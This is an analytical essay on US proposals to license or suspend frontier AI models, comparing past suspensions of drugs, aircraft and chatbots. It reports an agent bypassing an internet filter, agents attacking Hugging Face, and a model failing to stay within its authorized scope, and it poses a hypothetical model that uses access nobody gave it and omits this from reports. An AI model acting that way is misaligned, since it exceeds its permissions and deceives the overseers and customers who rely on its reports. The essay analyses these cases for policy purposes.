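Trahan has been rewriting her proposal. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not yet signed on to the changes. The new version would expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Politico did not report any change to the emergency orders.

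The larger dispute concerns state law. The July bill would have barred states from imposing new requirements on developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. The sponsors aimed that clause at laws in California, New York and Illinois, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. An outline that Trahan released on November 19 would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Technology companies want a single national rulebook, so this change removes much of their reason to support the bill. The change may also lose Republican votes, which Democrats will need to end a Senate filibuster.

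Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that members of both parties support compulsory risk frameworks for frontier developers, though the law firm thinks divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Cruz hopes the parties can find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk" in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. A stop power limited to catastrophes fits that goal better than a license does.

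Democrats have not decided whether to set up a special committee on AI or leave the subject to the existing ones, which could cost them time. They also have to decide who should hold the power to stop a model. Keeping the July text would be awkward because it gives that power to a Commerce Secretary whom House Democrats are investigating.

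## The case against licensing

President Trump opposes a license, and he has resisted lighter rules too. According to a 2026 Hoover Institution paper, his executive order of June 2 was a scaled-back version of a more ambitious draft, which he withdrew to avoid hindering American leadership in AI. On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging slower development. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reported that two days later Trump asked on Truth Social when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". He also called the claim that AI will take over the world a "hoax".

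Senator Ted Cruz blocked the AI Safety Board bill but joined the Senate talks on a power to stop unsafe models. The negotiators discussed involving federal courts in decisions to stop models and letting the Commerce Secretary send government auditors to test companies' products, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Trump said the same week that existing authorities were adequate. Trump and Cruz therefore differ over whether Washington needs a new power to stop a model, but neither has backed a license for every release.

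### Who would obey a license

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2023 that licensing would be hard to enforce, in AI as Normal Technology's *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. A malicious developer can ignore a license requirement. To catch one, the government would have to make data centers report customers who use a lot of computing power, which works only while dangerous models take a lot of computing power to train. Between 2012 and 2019, the cost of training an image classifier to a fixed standard fell 44-fold. Narayanan and Kapoor estimated that a developer could train Falcon, then one of the best open models, for less than $1 million, using 384 Nvidia chips for 60 days. At the hourly rental prices they give, the bill would be between about $0.8 million and $2.3 million, so their estimate assumes a low price,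 though this doesn't affect their point about falling costs.

A license limited to the largest models would be easier to enforce, but Narayanan and Kapoor think it would work for only a few years, until many more groups could afford to train equally capable models. It also would not bind foreign developers or recall weights already published. Even a few years' delay could be useful, though. Anthropic's Project Glasswing rests on the idea that defenders benefit from having a strong hacking model before attackers do.

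*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, argues for resilience instead of licensing, meaning that governments should make society better at absorbing AI-related harm, whoever built the model. This is sensible advice about hacking, because defenders can patch software, but it is less useful when a model deceives its own developer, who may not know there is anything to defend against.

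### Whether an agency could judge the evidence

*White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that it is unclear how a government program could certify a model as safe. Models still hallucinate, meaning they confidently state false things, and developers with full access to them cannot predict or eliminate these errors. A certificate would therefore give "at most a false sense of security".

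This is a good argument against any agency that promises safety. An agency could promise less, such as a limit on how often known jailbreaks work. And if developers can't predict how their models will fail, their own decisions to release them are also poorly informed.

In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), Guha, Ho and colleagues examined whether disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing were feasible. They warned that lawyers propose rules that may be technically impossible, while computer scientists propose fixes that may be illegal. In an earlier Stanford HAI policy brief, *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), they expected a single AI super-regulator to clash with agencies that already regulate particular uses. They also argued that officials cannot apply a phrase like "dangerous capabilities" uniformly without clear guidance. The very broad definition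 of loss of control in the 2025 Hawley-Blumenthal bill supports this concern.

Some critics of licensing preferred incident reports and outside audits under government oversight, which would let officials learn about risks and check companies' claims without a drastic increase in staff. The FRONTIER Act uses both. But someone must still decide whether the evidence is good enough to return a suspended model to service, and that takes the technical skill that critics say the government lacks.

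Opponents of licensing who accept a stop power therefore have a staffing problem of their own. A licensing agency can schedule its reviews, but an official considering an emergency order may need experts within hours. The government already has some experts at CAISI. Google, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to share early versions of their models with CAISI, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*, and CAISI tested Fable 5's safeguards in June. But a few weeks' work on one model is much less than a licensing agency would have to do.

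The FDA once had too few reviewers. In 1992 Congress let it charge drug companies fees to hire more, and reviews became much faster. An AI agency could charge developers, which can easily afford it. It would have more trouble hiring staff than raising money, because those companies pay far more. The Romney bill's 50 special hires might have been enough to review a few models a year, but not every retrained version.

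### Incumbents and the licensor

Economists have an answer to Trump's question about industries that ask for regulation. Harold Demsetz observed that utilities often sought it because they disliked competition, and the American Enterprise Institute article cites him in explaining why economists were less surprised than most when Sam Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency in 2023. OpenAI and Anthropic can absorb the cost of approval much more easily than a startup can. Altman was still recommending mandatory government review of models when he toured the Capitol in June 2026, according to Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal*.

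Narayanan and Kapoor also object to the effects of a few companies dominating the market. When thousands of apps run on one model, a single security flaw exposes all of them. If every employer screens applicants with the same model, a person it rejects may be turned down everywhere. Licensed companies could also dismiss their critics as outsiders who don't understand the risks.

Market concentration would also make suspensions harder to use. When Fable 5 went offline, its customers had alternatives. If licensing left only two or three developers, a suspension would disrupt far more of the economy, and the regulator might hesitate to order one or hurry to lift it. Suspensions are also riskier for small developers. Anthropic could sell its other models during the June suspension, but a startup with a single model might not survive 19 days without revenue.

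A license could shut out competition even if some developers evaded it, because honest startups might give up while criminals and foreign laboratories carried on. How many startups would give up depends on the threshold. A developer that can pay for a training run above 10^26 operations can probably pay for the tests, so a license at that level would burden few small companies today. It would burden more of them as training gets cheaper, unless Congress raised the threshold.

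Capture can also happen when no company is trying to exclude rivals. The Federal Aviation Administration, which must certify every new airliner, let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. An agency that depends on a company's experts tends to see a problem as the company sees it. An AI regulator would face the same pressure whether it was licensing new models or reviewing suspended ones, and so would the private verifiers in the FRONTIER Act, whom developers would choose. Government testers with direct access to the model would reduce this dependence, but critics doubt the government can hire the staff.

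### An official with a veto

Opponents also fear that officials would use licensing to reward friends and punish enemies. The June order against Anthropic, which was already in a dispute with the Pentagon, makes this fear reasonable, although nobody has proved retaliation. Licensing would give officials many more opportunities for favoritism and retaliation, because every release would need their approval. Under a strict rule modeled on drug approval, they could punish a developer by leaving its application undecided, whereas a stop order requires them to act and give a reason.

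Supporters of licensing usually answer that the agency should be independent, like the oversight body that Senators Blumenthal and Hawley proposed in 2023, but it might not stay independent for long. Congress has tried to protect some regulators by giving their members fixed terms, with mixed results. In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, before his term ended. The Federal Trade Commission was also meant to be independent of the president, but its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is now one of four officials leading Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates federal AI policy, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

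But Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suspended Fable 5 without any licensing law, so refusing to pass one does not keep politics out. A license might give a developer more protection once its model is on sale. American law generally entitles a license holder to notice and a hearing before the government takes the license away, and Anthropic got no hearing in June. According to the 2025 paper *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, due process requires the government to define clearly when a developer acquires a legal interest in its model. If Congress specified that the interest begins with approval, a developer could demand fair procedures for any later suspension. The paper also finds that the First Amendment may protect some algorithms or outputs but would not rule out regulation.

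A license thus increases the danger of political misuse before release and could reduce it afterwards. Congress could limit the danger before release by letting a developer release its model if the regulator misses a deadline, which would take away an official's power to punish by delay. The official could still refuse for a bad reason, but would have to justify the refusal in writing and defend it in court.

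Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, publishes a newsletter that covered the Fable 5 case in *Fable's Return and Fallout*. In an unsigned comment there, the newsletter questioned whether governments should intervene in releases at all, since regulatory capture could leave only a few models on the market. If they do intervene, it called for companies to know what standards they have to meet and for the process to be "fair, stable, transparent, and reasonably permissive". The newsletter disclosed that Ng sits on the board of Amazon, which reported the jailbreak. The demand for predictable standards is hard to dispute, and supporters of licensing could make it too.

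### The laws that already apply

Trump's claim that existing authorities are adequate has some support. According to Crowell & Moring, private plaintiffs, state attorneys general, the Federal Trade Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission are among those investigating harms from AI more and more aggressively. Some states also require developers to report critical incidents, and Illinois requires safety audits. Liability has an advantage over licensing because a company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to prevent it even when no official has thought of the danger.

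Liability is a weaker answer to the failures that most worry supporters of licensing. If a model deceives its developer but hurts nobody, there is no victim to bring a lawsuit. If it contributes to a catastrophe, the damages could exceed everything the company owns. Federal computer-crime law largely concerns people who intend to break in, and OpenAI did not intend its agents to attack Hugging Face. A lawsuit over damages also does not decide whether the model may return to service. Unless a judge issues an injunction, the developer can keep operating the model during the case, which may take years.

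Existing law did apply to Fable 5 in June, but Lutnick used export controls, which include no criteria for judging whether an AI model has been repaired.

### The White House Accord

The Trump administration prefers companies to regulate themselves. CBS News reported in September that David Sacks told them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". On September 29, Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments.

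Each company agreed to four layers of checks. Internal controls would monitor its models' abilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, and would keep the models from hacking into systems. An internal team would make sure the controls worked and staff fixed any problems. An independent outside auditor or evaluator would assess the controls, and an independent committee of the company's board would oversee everyone involved.

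These commitments cover more kinds of failure than the FRONTIER Act's stop power. Under them, a model that deceived its developer would be a problem for the internal team to fix even if no catastrophe was imminent.

The Accord is much weaker on enforcement and on what should happen after a failure. In the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the companies promise to fix problems, but they do not promise to take a faulty model offline, report it to the government or publish the auditor's findings. The developer would decide when its model could return to service, subject to its own board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord sets up no common auditor or single testing method. Two companies could therefore pass their audits by meeting quite different standards.

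On December 3 the administration and the signatories agreed on deadlines, Reuters reported. By December 31 each company should have an internal team and an outside auditor, and announce a process for its controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due on January 31, so the auditors will start work before they know what minimum to check for. The board committees are supposed to review compliance by the same date.

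The signatories also promised to meet regularly to agree on standards, which carries a legal risk. According to Crowell & Moring, plaintiffs have filed antitrust suits alleging that the companies coordinated to slow AI development. CBS News reported that lawmakers have proposed an antitrust waiver that would let companies cooperate on safety. Self-regulation by rival companies may therefore need an act of Congress too.

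### Pauses without a regulator

The companies have sometimes held back without being ordered to. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI decided for itself when to pause training and when to resume it. It paused some reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, for two weeks. The pause covered the training that prepares its latest models for release, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28.

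OpenAI stopped training again within a month. On September 20, an agent in a training run got around a filter on its internet access and sent queries to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI ended that run and said it would pause other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models. AP's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident that it had additional safeguards. Because the two reports gave different causes and no test for resuming had been published, outsiders could not tell what OpenAI had to fix.

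OpenAI also held back a finished product, GPT-6.1 Astra, a new version of its flagship model. It shelved the October public release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). This is the best evidence for the opponents of licensing, because OpenAI acted on a behavioral failure before release, and no official had to prove that a catastrophe was near. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary probably could not have stopped the same model on the same evidence.

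But OpenAI made that decision while Congress was debating new laws and OpenAI's agents were in the news. The company may be less careful when fewer people are watching. It could also reverse the decision and release GPT-6.1 Astra without showing anyone outside the company that the model now stays within its limits.

In February 2026 Anthropic removed from its safety policy a voluntary pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic's reasoning is understandable, since a company that stops alone may lose customers to a less careful rival without making anyone safer. That reasoning also supports a legal requirement, which would bind the rival too if American law could reach it.

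## How suspended drugs, aircraft, cars and chatbots came back

OpenAI decided for itself when its paused training could resume. A government agency usually decides when a suspended drug, aircraft or driverless car can return, and some agencies have done so for decades. Governments have also blocked chatbots, including ChatGPT and Grok, and later let them return. Regulators in these cases accepted very different kinds of proof that a fault was under control.

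### The clinical hold

The FDA issues clinical holds, its orders to stop a drug trial, so often that it has a manual for them. The Wall Street Journal counted an average of 664 holds a year from 2017 to 2021, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *FDA pauses studies of experimental drugs more often than it used to* (2023).

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Clinical holds and requests for modification* (2010) lets the FDA halt a trial if it would expose people to an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury, or if the company has not provided enough information to assess the risk. Missing information is therefore enough to halt a trial, whereas the FRONTIER Act would require a finding of imminent catastrophic risk.

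Unless patients are in immediate and serious danger, the FDA tries to settle the problem with the company before imposing a clinical hold. It can impose the hold by telephone but must explain its reasons in writing within 30 days. The FDA manual *IND Clinical Holds* (2018) says the letter must also set out the steps the company has to take. The director of the division that reviews the drug decides whether to impose or lift a hold and cannot delegate either decision. A drug company can look up who can lift a hold, but House members had to ask the Commerce Department who could restore access to Fable 5.

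To restart the trial, the company sends a "complete response" that addresses every deficiency in the letter. If the response is incomplete, FDA staff must say so within 14 days, and the review clock does not start. Otherwise the agency has 30 days to reply with reasons. It can lift the hold, keep it or replace it with a partial hold, which allows some of the work under restrictions. If the agency misses the deadline, the trial stays suspended. A hold has no expiry date, though the company can ask for reconsideration.

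A partial hold is useful when a risk is acceptable for some people but not for others. In July 2014 the FDA halted a trial of an Ebola drug, TKM-Ebola, because healthy volunteers had raised levels of cytokines, proteins that help drive inflammation. In August it eased the order to a partial hold, which made it possible to treat infected patients, according to *Humanitarian Access to Unapproved Interventions in Public Health Emergencies of International Concern*. Someone with Ebola has good reason to accept a risk that a healthy volunteer should not. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used similar reasoning when he let a list of approved institutions use Mythos 5 before the public regained access to Fable 5.

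Of 33 publicly announced holds on cell and gene therapies from 2020 to 2022, the FDA had lifted about 80% by the time researchers finished tracking them, and those holds lasted 6.2 months on average. The FDA most often asked the company to change the trial's protocol, the plan that sets out who receives the drug and how. These 33 holds may not be typical, because at the rate the Journal counted, the FDA would have imposed roughly 2,000 in those three years. Restarting a trial is also easier than putting a product back on sale, because a trial involves far fewer people and doctors are already watching them.

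### Two drugs that returned to the market

In 2002 alosetron, a treatment for irritable bowel syndrome sold as Lotronex, became the first drug the FDA let return after a safety withdrawal, according to BioCentury's *FDA finds a way for Lotronex* (2002). The FDA had approved it in February 2000 and by November knew of at least 49 cases of ischemic colitis (intestinal damage caused by reduced blood flow) and 21 serious complications of constipation. Some patients had died.

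The FDA offered Glaxo Wellcome, the manufacturer of alosetron, a way to keep the drug on sale under restricted distribution and close monitoring, but the company withdrew it. *Bowel drug to go back on market* recounts that patients who had relied on the drug then wrote letters, telephoned and testified in public to get it back. The company, by then GlaxoSmithKline, reopened talks and applied in December 2001. FDA advisory committees recommended restoring access in April 2002, and the agency agreed on June 7, about 19 months after the withdrawal.

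The drug itself had not changed. By March 2002 the FDA had received reports of 84 cases of ischemic colitis and 113 serious complications of constipation, many more than it knew of at the withdrawal. The FDA made the drug acceptable by limiting who could take it. The new label covered only women with severe, diarrhea-predominant disease that conventional treatment had not helped (FDA, 2002), and doctors had to enroll in a program run by the manufacturer to prescribe it. Victor Raczkowski, an FDA official, told reporters there had been "a lot of pressure not to do it" but that patient demand was strong.

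The consumer group Public Citizen, which had petitioned for the drug's removal in 2000, thought the program was too lax. It also objected to GlaxoSmithKline running the program, because the company had a financial reason to play down problems (Public Citizen's *Allowing Lotronex Back on the Market Will Endanger Patients*). The FDA kept the restrictions for years and then carried them over into a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy, a safety program it can require for a dangerous drug.

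The other drug, natalizumab, treats multiple sclerosis. The FDA approved it in November 2004, and its makers, Biogen Idec and Elan, sold it as Tysabri. They withdrew it in February 2005, after three trial patients developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a brain infection that often kills or disables. The FDA put the trials on hold the same month.

Doctors then evaluated 3,116 of the 3,417 patients who had recently received the drug in trials and confirmed no cases beyond the original three. That gave a rate of about 1 in 1,000, although with so few cases the true rate could plausibly have been from 0.2 to 2.8 in 1,000. The FDA let a trial resume in February 2006 and consulted its advisory committee in March. On June 5 it allowed sales again, about 16 months after the withdrawal, according to the FDA's *Questions and Answers on Natalizumab (marketed as Tysabri)* (2006).

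When Tysabri returned to the market, only registered doctors, pharmacies and infusion centers could handle it, and only enrolled patients could receive it. Each patient needed a brain scan before starting and an evaluation after three months, after six months, and every six months from then on. Patients were not supposed to take any other multiple sclerosis drug with it. The companies ran the program and reported to the FDA. The agency acknowledged that more patients would die, FDAnews (2006) reported. Steven Galson, who directed the agency's drug center, said that "the benefits of this drug outweigh the risks for MS," according to California Healthline's *FDA Approves Restricted Return of Tysabri*.

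The risk was higher than the trials had suggested. By August 2023 nearly 117,000 Americans had taken natalizumab and 246 had developed PML, a rate of about 2.1 in 1,000, according to Practical Neurology's *Update on Risk of PML Infection Associated with Tysabri* (2024). Biogen put the worldwide rate at 3.43 in 1,000 by February 2024, above the top of the range from the trials. The risk increases with time on the drug, and patients in the 2005 evaluation had received only about 18 monthly doses on average.

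Doctors can now judge a patient's risk of PML much better, using a blood test for antibodies to the JC virus, which causes the disease. *Natalizumab-associated progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy* (Glenn, Berger and McEntire, 2025) puts the risk at about 1 in 10,000 for patients without the antibodies and about 1 in 113 for those with high levels who have taken the drug for two to four years. The US rate of PML rose steeply until 2015 and then stopped rising. Researchers from Biogen and a statistics company attribute the end of the rise to better sorting of patients by risk. The timing fits, but Biogen has an interest in that explanation.

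The FDA had good evidence in 2006, but only about short-term use. Registration and regular checks were useful because the agency's estimate could be wrong, and it turned out to be. A regulator that returned an AI model to service after a few weeks of testing would also know little about what the model does over months of use.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration grounded the 737 MAX on March 13, 2019, after two fatal crashes. In both, flight-control software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because one sensor gave a false reading. This is the closest of these cases to a behavioral failure in an AI model, since the system worked against its operators. But the fault was far easier to diagnose, because engineers could trace it to a particular function and rewrite that function. Boeing changed the software to compare two sensors and limited how often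 it could act.

FAA Administrator Steve Dickson signed the order ending the Boeing 737 MAX's grounding on November 18, 2020 (FAA, *737 MAX Timeline*, 2020). The grounding had lasted 20 months, the longest of any jetliner in US history (Levin, *FAA gives Boeing 737 Max the green light to fly again*, 2020). Dickson said he had "100 percent confidence" in the plane. Relatives of the crash victims and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader criticized the review and the agency's ties to Boeing (Flying, *FAA Approves 737 Max Service*, 2020).

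Under the FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2020), airlines could not fly the planes again until they had done the corrective work required by a separate directive, completed maintenance and put their pilots through new training. The FAA thus cleared the design first, and each aircraft only after the work on it was complete. Returning a suspended AI model to service should be simpler when the model runs only on its developer's servers, because the developer can install one repair for every user. It would be harder if customers had adapted their own copies.

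The FAA could approve the plane's return only for the United States. On the same day, it sent a *Continued Airworthiness Notification to the International Community* (2020) to aviation authorities abroad. FlightGlobal (2020) reported the FAA as saying that the foreign regulators who had reviewed the changes had indicated they would be confident enough to validate the plane themselves. Europe's regulator did so in January 2021, and China's in December 2021, more than a year after the FAA. Fable 5 returned worldwide all at once because the United States was the only country that had suspended it. If several governments suspended the same model, its developer might have to satisfy each one separately.

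Regulators tend to test a returning product for the fault that got it suspended, which can leave other faults unaddressed. MCAS caused no further trouble after the 737 MAX returned to service, but in January 2024 a panel blew off a MAX 9 in flight, and the FAA grounded 171 aircraft for nearly three weeks for inspection. Bolts were missing, a manufacturing fault that the 2020 conditions for the plane's return had not addressed.

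### Cruise, which did not come back

On October 2, 2023, a car in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, owned by General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. On October 24 the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits to test and operate cars without a driver (California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023)).

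The California DMV suspended Cruise's permits because it considered the cars unsafe for the public and said Cruise had misrepresented safety information, according to Auto Dealer Today's *California DMV Suspends Cruise Permits* (2023). KQED's *California DMV Pumps the Brakes on Cruise Driverless Taxis in San Francisco* reported that Cruise had not disclosed the full details of the collision. The alleged misrepresentation matters more for a return to service because a regulator relies on the company for most of its evidence. Cruise could fix the software that had moved the car, but the DMV then had to decide whether to believe the company's account of the fix.

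The papers that the California DMV served on Cruise included a form for applying to get its permits back, *Request for Reinstatement* (2023). The department's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) said there was "no set time for a suspension" and that the permits would be restored only once Cruise had met the department's requirements to its satisfaction. Cruise also had to satisfy the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates ride-hailing and some other for-hire transportation and had suspended the company too.

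Within days Cruise grounded its driverless cars everywhere, saying it wanted to "earn public trust" (Hull and Welch, 2023, *GM's Cruise grounds its entire fleet of driverless vehicles*). It never resumed driverless service in California. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, so the state never had to decide whether Cruise's cars were safe again.

### ChatGPT in Italy

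On March 31, 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, barred OpenAI from processing Italian users' data. It had learned on March 20 of a ChatGPT breach that exposed users' conversations and subscribers' payment information, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*. OpenAI responded to the order by blocking access to ChatGPT from Italy, and Anthropic later did much the same with Fable 5.

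Less than two weeks later the Garante published its conditions. OpenAI had until April 30 to give people more information, to let users and non-users exercise their rights over their data, and to establish a legal basis for training on users' data. The authority would lift its order "only in that case," according to the Garante's *ChatGPT* (2023).

OpenAI restored the service on April 28, four weeks after the ban. It had sent the Garante a note describing its changes, including new information for users and easier ways to exercise their rights, as ANSA (2023) reported. Users could now keep their conversations out of training. The Garante expressed satisfaction, but it had mainly obtained website changes that OpenAI could make in a few weeks. Lewis Silkin's *At the speed of AI* (2023) pointed out that it was still unclear whether OpenAI had collected its older training data lawfully or would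 delete it on request.

The Garante let the product return while it continued to investigate the company, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy, but OpenAI still under review* (2023). In December 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million over its handling of personal data, and OpenAI said it would appeal. This approach let Italians use ChatGPT during an inquiry that took more than a year and a half, and the authority could still punish the company. But it would work badly for a fault that could cause serious harm during the inquiry.

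### Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia

In January 2026 people were using Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualized fake images of real women and of children. Indonesia became the first country to block it. Malaysia followed within a day, on January 11, after earlier warnings had failed. Malaysia complained that Grok's safeguards depended largely on users reporting images after the fact, according to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore. The Philippines announced a ban on January 15. All three governments presented their bans as conditional and meant to correct the problem.

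Malaysia's communications regulator also appointed lawyers to begin legal proceedings (The Sun Malaysia's *Malaysia lifts suspension on Musk’s Grok chatbot* (2026)). It restored access to Grok on January 23, twelve days after the block. Officials had met representatives of X, Musk's social network, two days earlier, and X had confirmed that the required safeguards were in place, according to Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026). In its statement, the regulator cited X's confirmation but no test of its own.

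Indonesia lifted its ban on Grok after about three weeks. X sent the communications minister a letter describing several layers of measures against misuse, and on February 1 the ministry said it was restoring access "on a conditional basis and under strict supervision", as The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026) reported. The official in charge, Alexander Sabar, said officials could re-evaluate the decision at any time (VOI's *X Corp Agree to Comply with Indonesian Law*). That condition is useful only if somebody keeps checking, which the ministry could do cheaply by asking Grok for forbidden images every week and publishing how often it produced them.

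The main fault in both Grok and Fable 5 was that safeguards did not stop users from getting harmful output. Such faults suit quick suspensions because a developer can add a filter in days and anyone can test it by trying to get past it. Neither case required a regulator to judge whether a model had stopped deceiving its developer.

### New limits, and who watches them

Almost every return came with new limits, monitoring or both.

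| Product | Time out of service | What the regulator accepted | Who ended the suspension | New limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alosetron | About 19 months | Narrower use and a risk program, backed by advisers | FDA | Severely ill women only; enrolled doctors |
| Natalizumab | About 16 months | Re-examination of trial patients and a risk program | FDA | Registered patients and clinics; regular checks |
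| Boeing 737 MAX | 20 months in the US | Redesigned software and international reviews | FAA administrator | Repairs, maintenance and pilot training before flight |
| Cruise | Did not return | Nothing | California DMV would have decided | None |
| ChatGPT in Italy | 4 weeks | OpenAI's account of its changes | Garante | More information and control for users; inquiry continued |
| Grok in Malaysia | 12 days | X's confirmation of new safeguards | Communications regulator | Extra safeguards |
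| Grok in Indonesia | About 3 weeks | X's written commitment | Communications ministry | Supervision; officials may re-evaluate |

The chatbots returned within weeks, while the drugs and the aircraft took more than a year. This is partly because software is quick to change and officials thought less was at stake. But the chatbot regulators also accepted much less evidence. The FDA had thousands of patients re-examined and the FAA reviewed a redesign, while the governments that had blocked Grok publicly relied on what X told them. Fable 5 returned in 19 days, as quickly as the other chatbots, although CAISI did test its new safeguards.

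Most of the new limits applied to users, such as patients who had to qualify for a drug and pilots who had to retrain. Limits on users work when the danger depends on who uses the product or how, but they would do less for a model that exceeded its authorized task no matter who was using it. The makers also did much of the monitoring themselves. Biogen's monitoring of natalizumab produced useful figures, partly because doctors had their own reasons to notice and report a brain infection. An AI developer monitoring a suspended model's return might be the only party able to see a problem.

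These seven suspensions are too few to show how often a return goes well, and they are not a random sample. All are well known, most of them because the product came back. They exclude the many drugs that companies withdrew for good, and an FDA official called natalizumab "one of the very rare cases" of a return. Demand also helped decide which products got another chance. Patients campaigned for alosetron and airlines had hundreds of grounded jets, but a product with few users may disappear even if its maker could have fixed it.

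## Who must prove what before a suspended model returns

The FDA keeps a drug trial on hold until the company has answered every deficiency in the agency's letter. Under the FRONTIER Act, an order suspending an AI model would end on a fixed date unless the Commerce Secretary justified it again. A developer whose evidence would not lift an FDA-style hold could therefore still return its model to service under the Act.

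A law on suspension must set a standard of proof as well as a burden of proof and a default rule. The standard specifies what must be proved and how convincing the evidence must be. The first requirement matters because it is much easier to show that a model misbehaves than that it is about to cause a catastrophe.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of long tasks. Its developer retrains it, and it then completes 100 test tasks without misbehaving. If the retraining had changed nothing, the model would have about a 13% chance of completing 100 typical tasks without misbehaving. If the developer had to show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen at all, the model would stay suspended, and the developer would need about 50 more tasks without misbehavior. If the regulator instead had to show that the model was still dangerous, the model would return to service, because the regulator would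 not have seen the retrained model do anything wrong.

### What each side chooses, and why

Supporters of licensing put the burden of proof on the developer. It has the logs, the staff who trained the model and the computers to test it, so it can produce evidence more easily than an agency can. They also think returning a dangerous model is a worse mistake than holding back a safe one. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, makes a similar argument about suspensions in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He writes that workplace safety law weighs harms against benefits, but that some mistakes with frontier AI cannot be undone.

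People who want regulators to have only the power to stop a model put the burden of proof on them. No developer can prove that its model will never misbehave, so if developers had to prove it, an official could suspend any model and keep it suspended by doing nothing.

Anthropic has moved toward a heavier burden for the government. In June, Anthropic (2026) published a policy framework with several options for blocking a model. Under one, an agency could restrict a model immediately if a catastrophe was imminent, but the restriction would expire after a set period unless a court upheld it. The company's draft bill, which leaked in October, drops that option, so the Commerce Department would have to wait for a judge even if it had found an imminent risk, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*.

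Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, who thinks the draft bill sets "an absurdly high bar". Calvin says the department would have to show that no alternative would prevent the catastrophe, and the court would not defer to the department's view. The court would also have to consider the harm a suspension would do to the developer. The rule on alternatives probably matters more, because a judge who had just found an imminent catastrophe would hardly let lost revenue outweigh it. If a developer offered a new filter, the department would have to show that the filter was not enough.

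Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI gives the best reason for a high bar. He writes that even people who take safety seriously might want a weaker shutdown power if they don't trust the executive branch to use it responsibly.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied to the critics that courts should apply "a meaningful standard" that still lets the government use the power when it needs to. Anthropic has said it will revise the draft, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. OpenAI's proposal, published eight days before Anthropic's framework, does not raise the question because its evaluator cannot block a model, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out.

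### A model that oversteps and hides it

Suppose a developer releases a model that has passed all its tests. Two months later, an outside evaluator studies long agent tasks, such as several hours of work on a customer's software. In 2% of them, the model uses access nobody gave it and omits this from its report to the customer. If customers run 50,000 such tasks a day, this happens about 1,000 times daily. Nobody has suffered serious harm yet.

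A licensing agency based on the FDA could easily suspend a model, because it would need to find only that the model no longer met the terms of its license or that the developer had not shown it was safe. The developer would probably be entitled to a hearing, but it would have to prove to the agency that the repair worked. If the developer sent nothing, or the agency never replied, the model would stay off the market.

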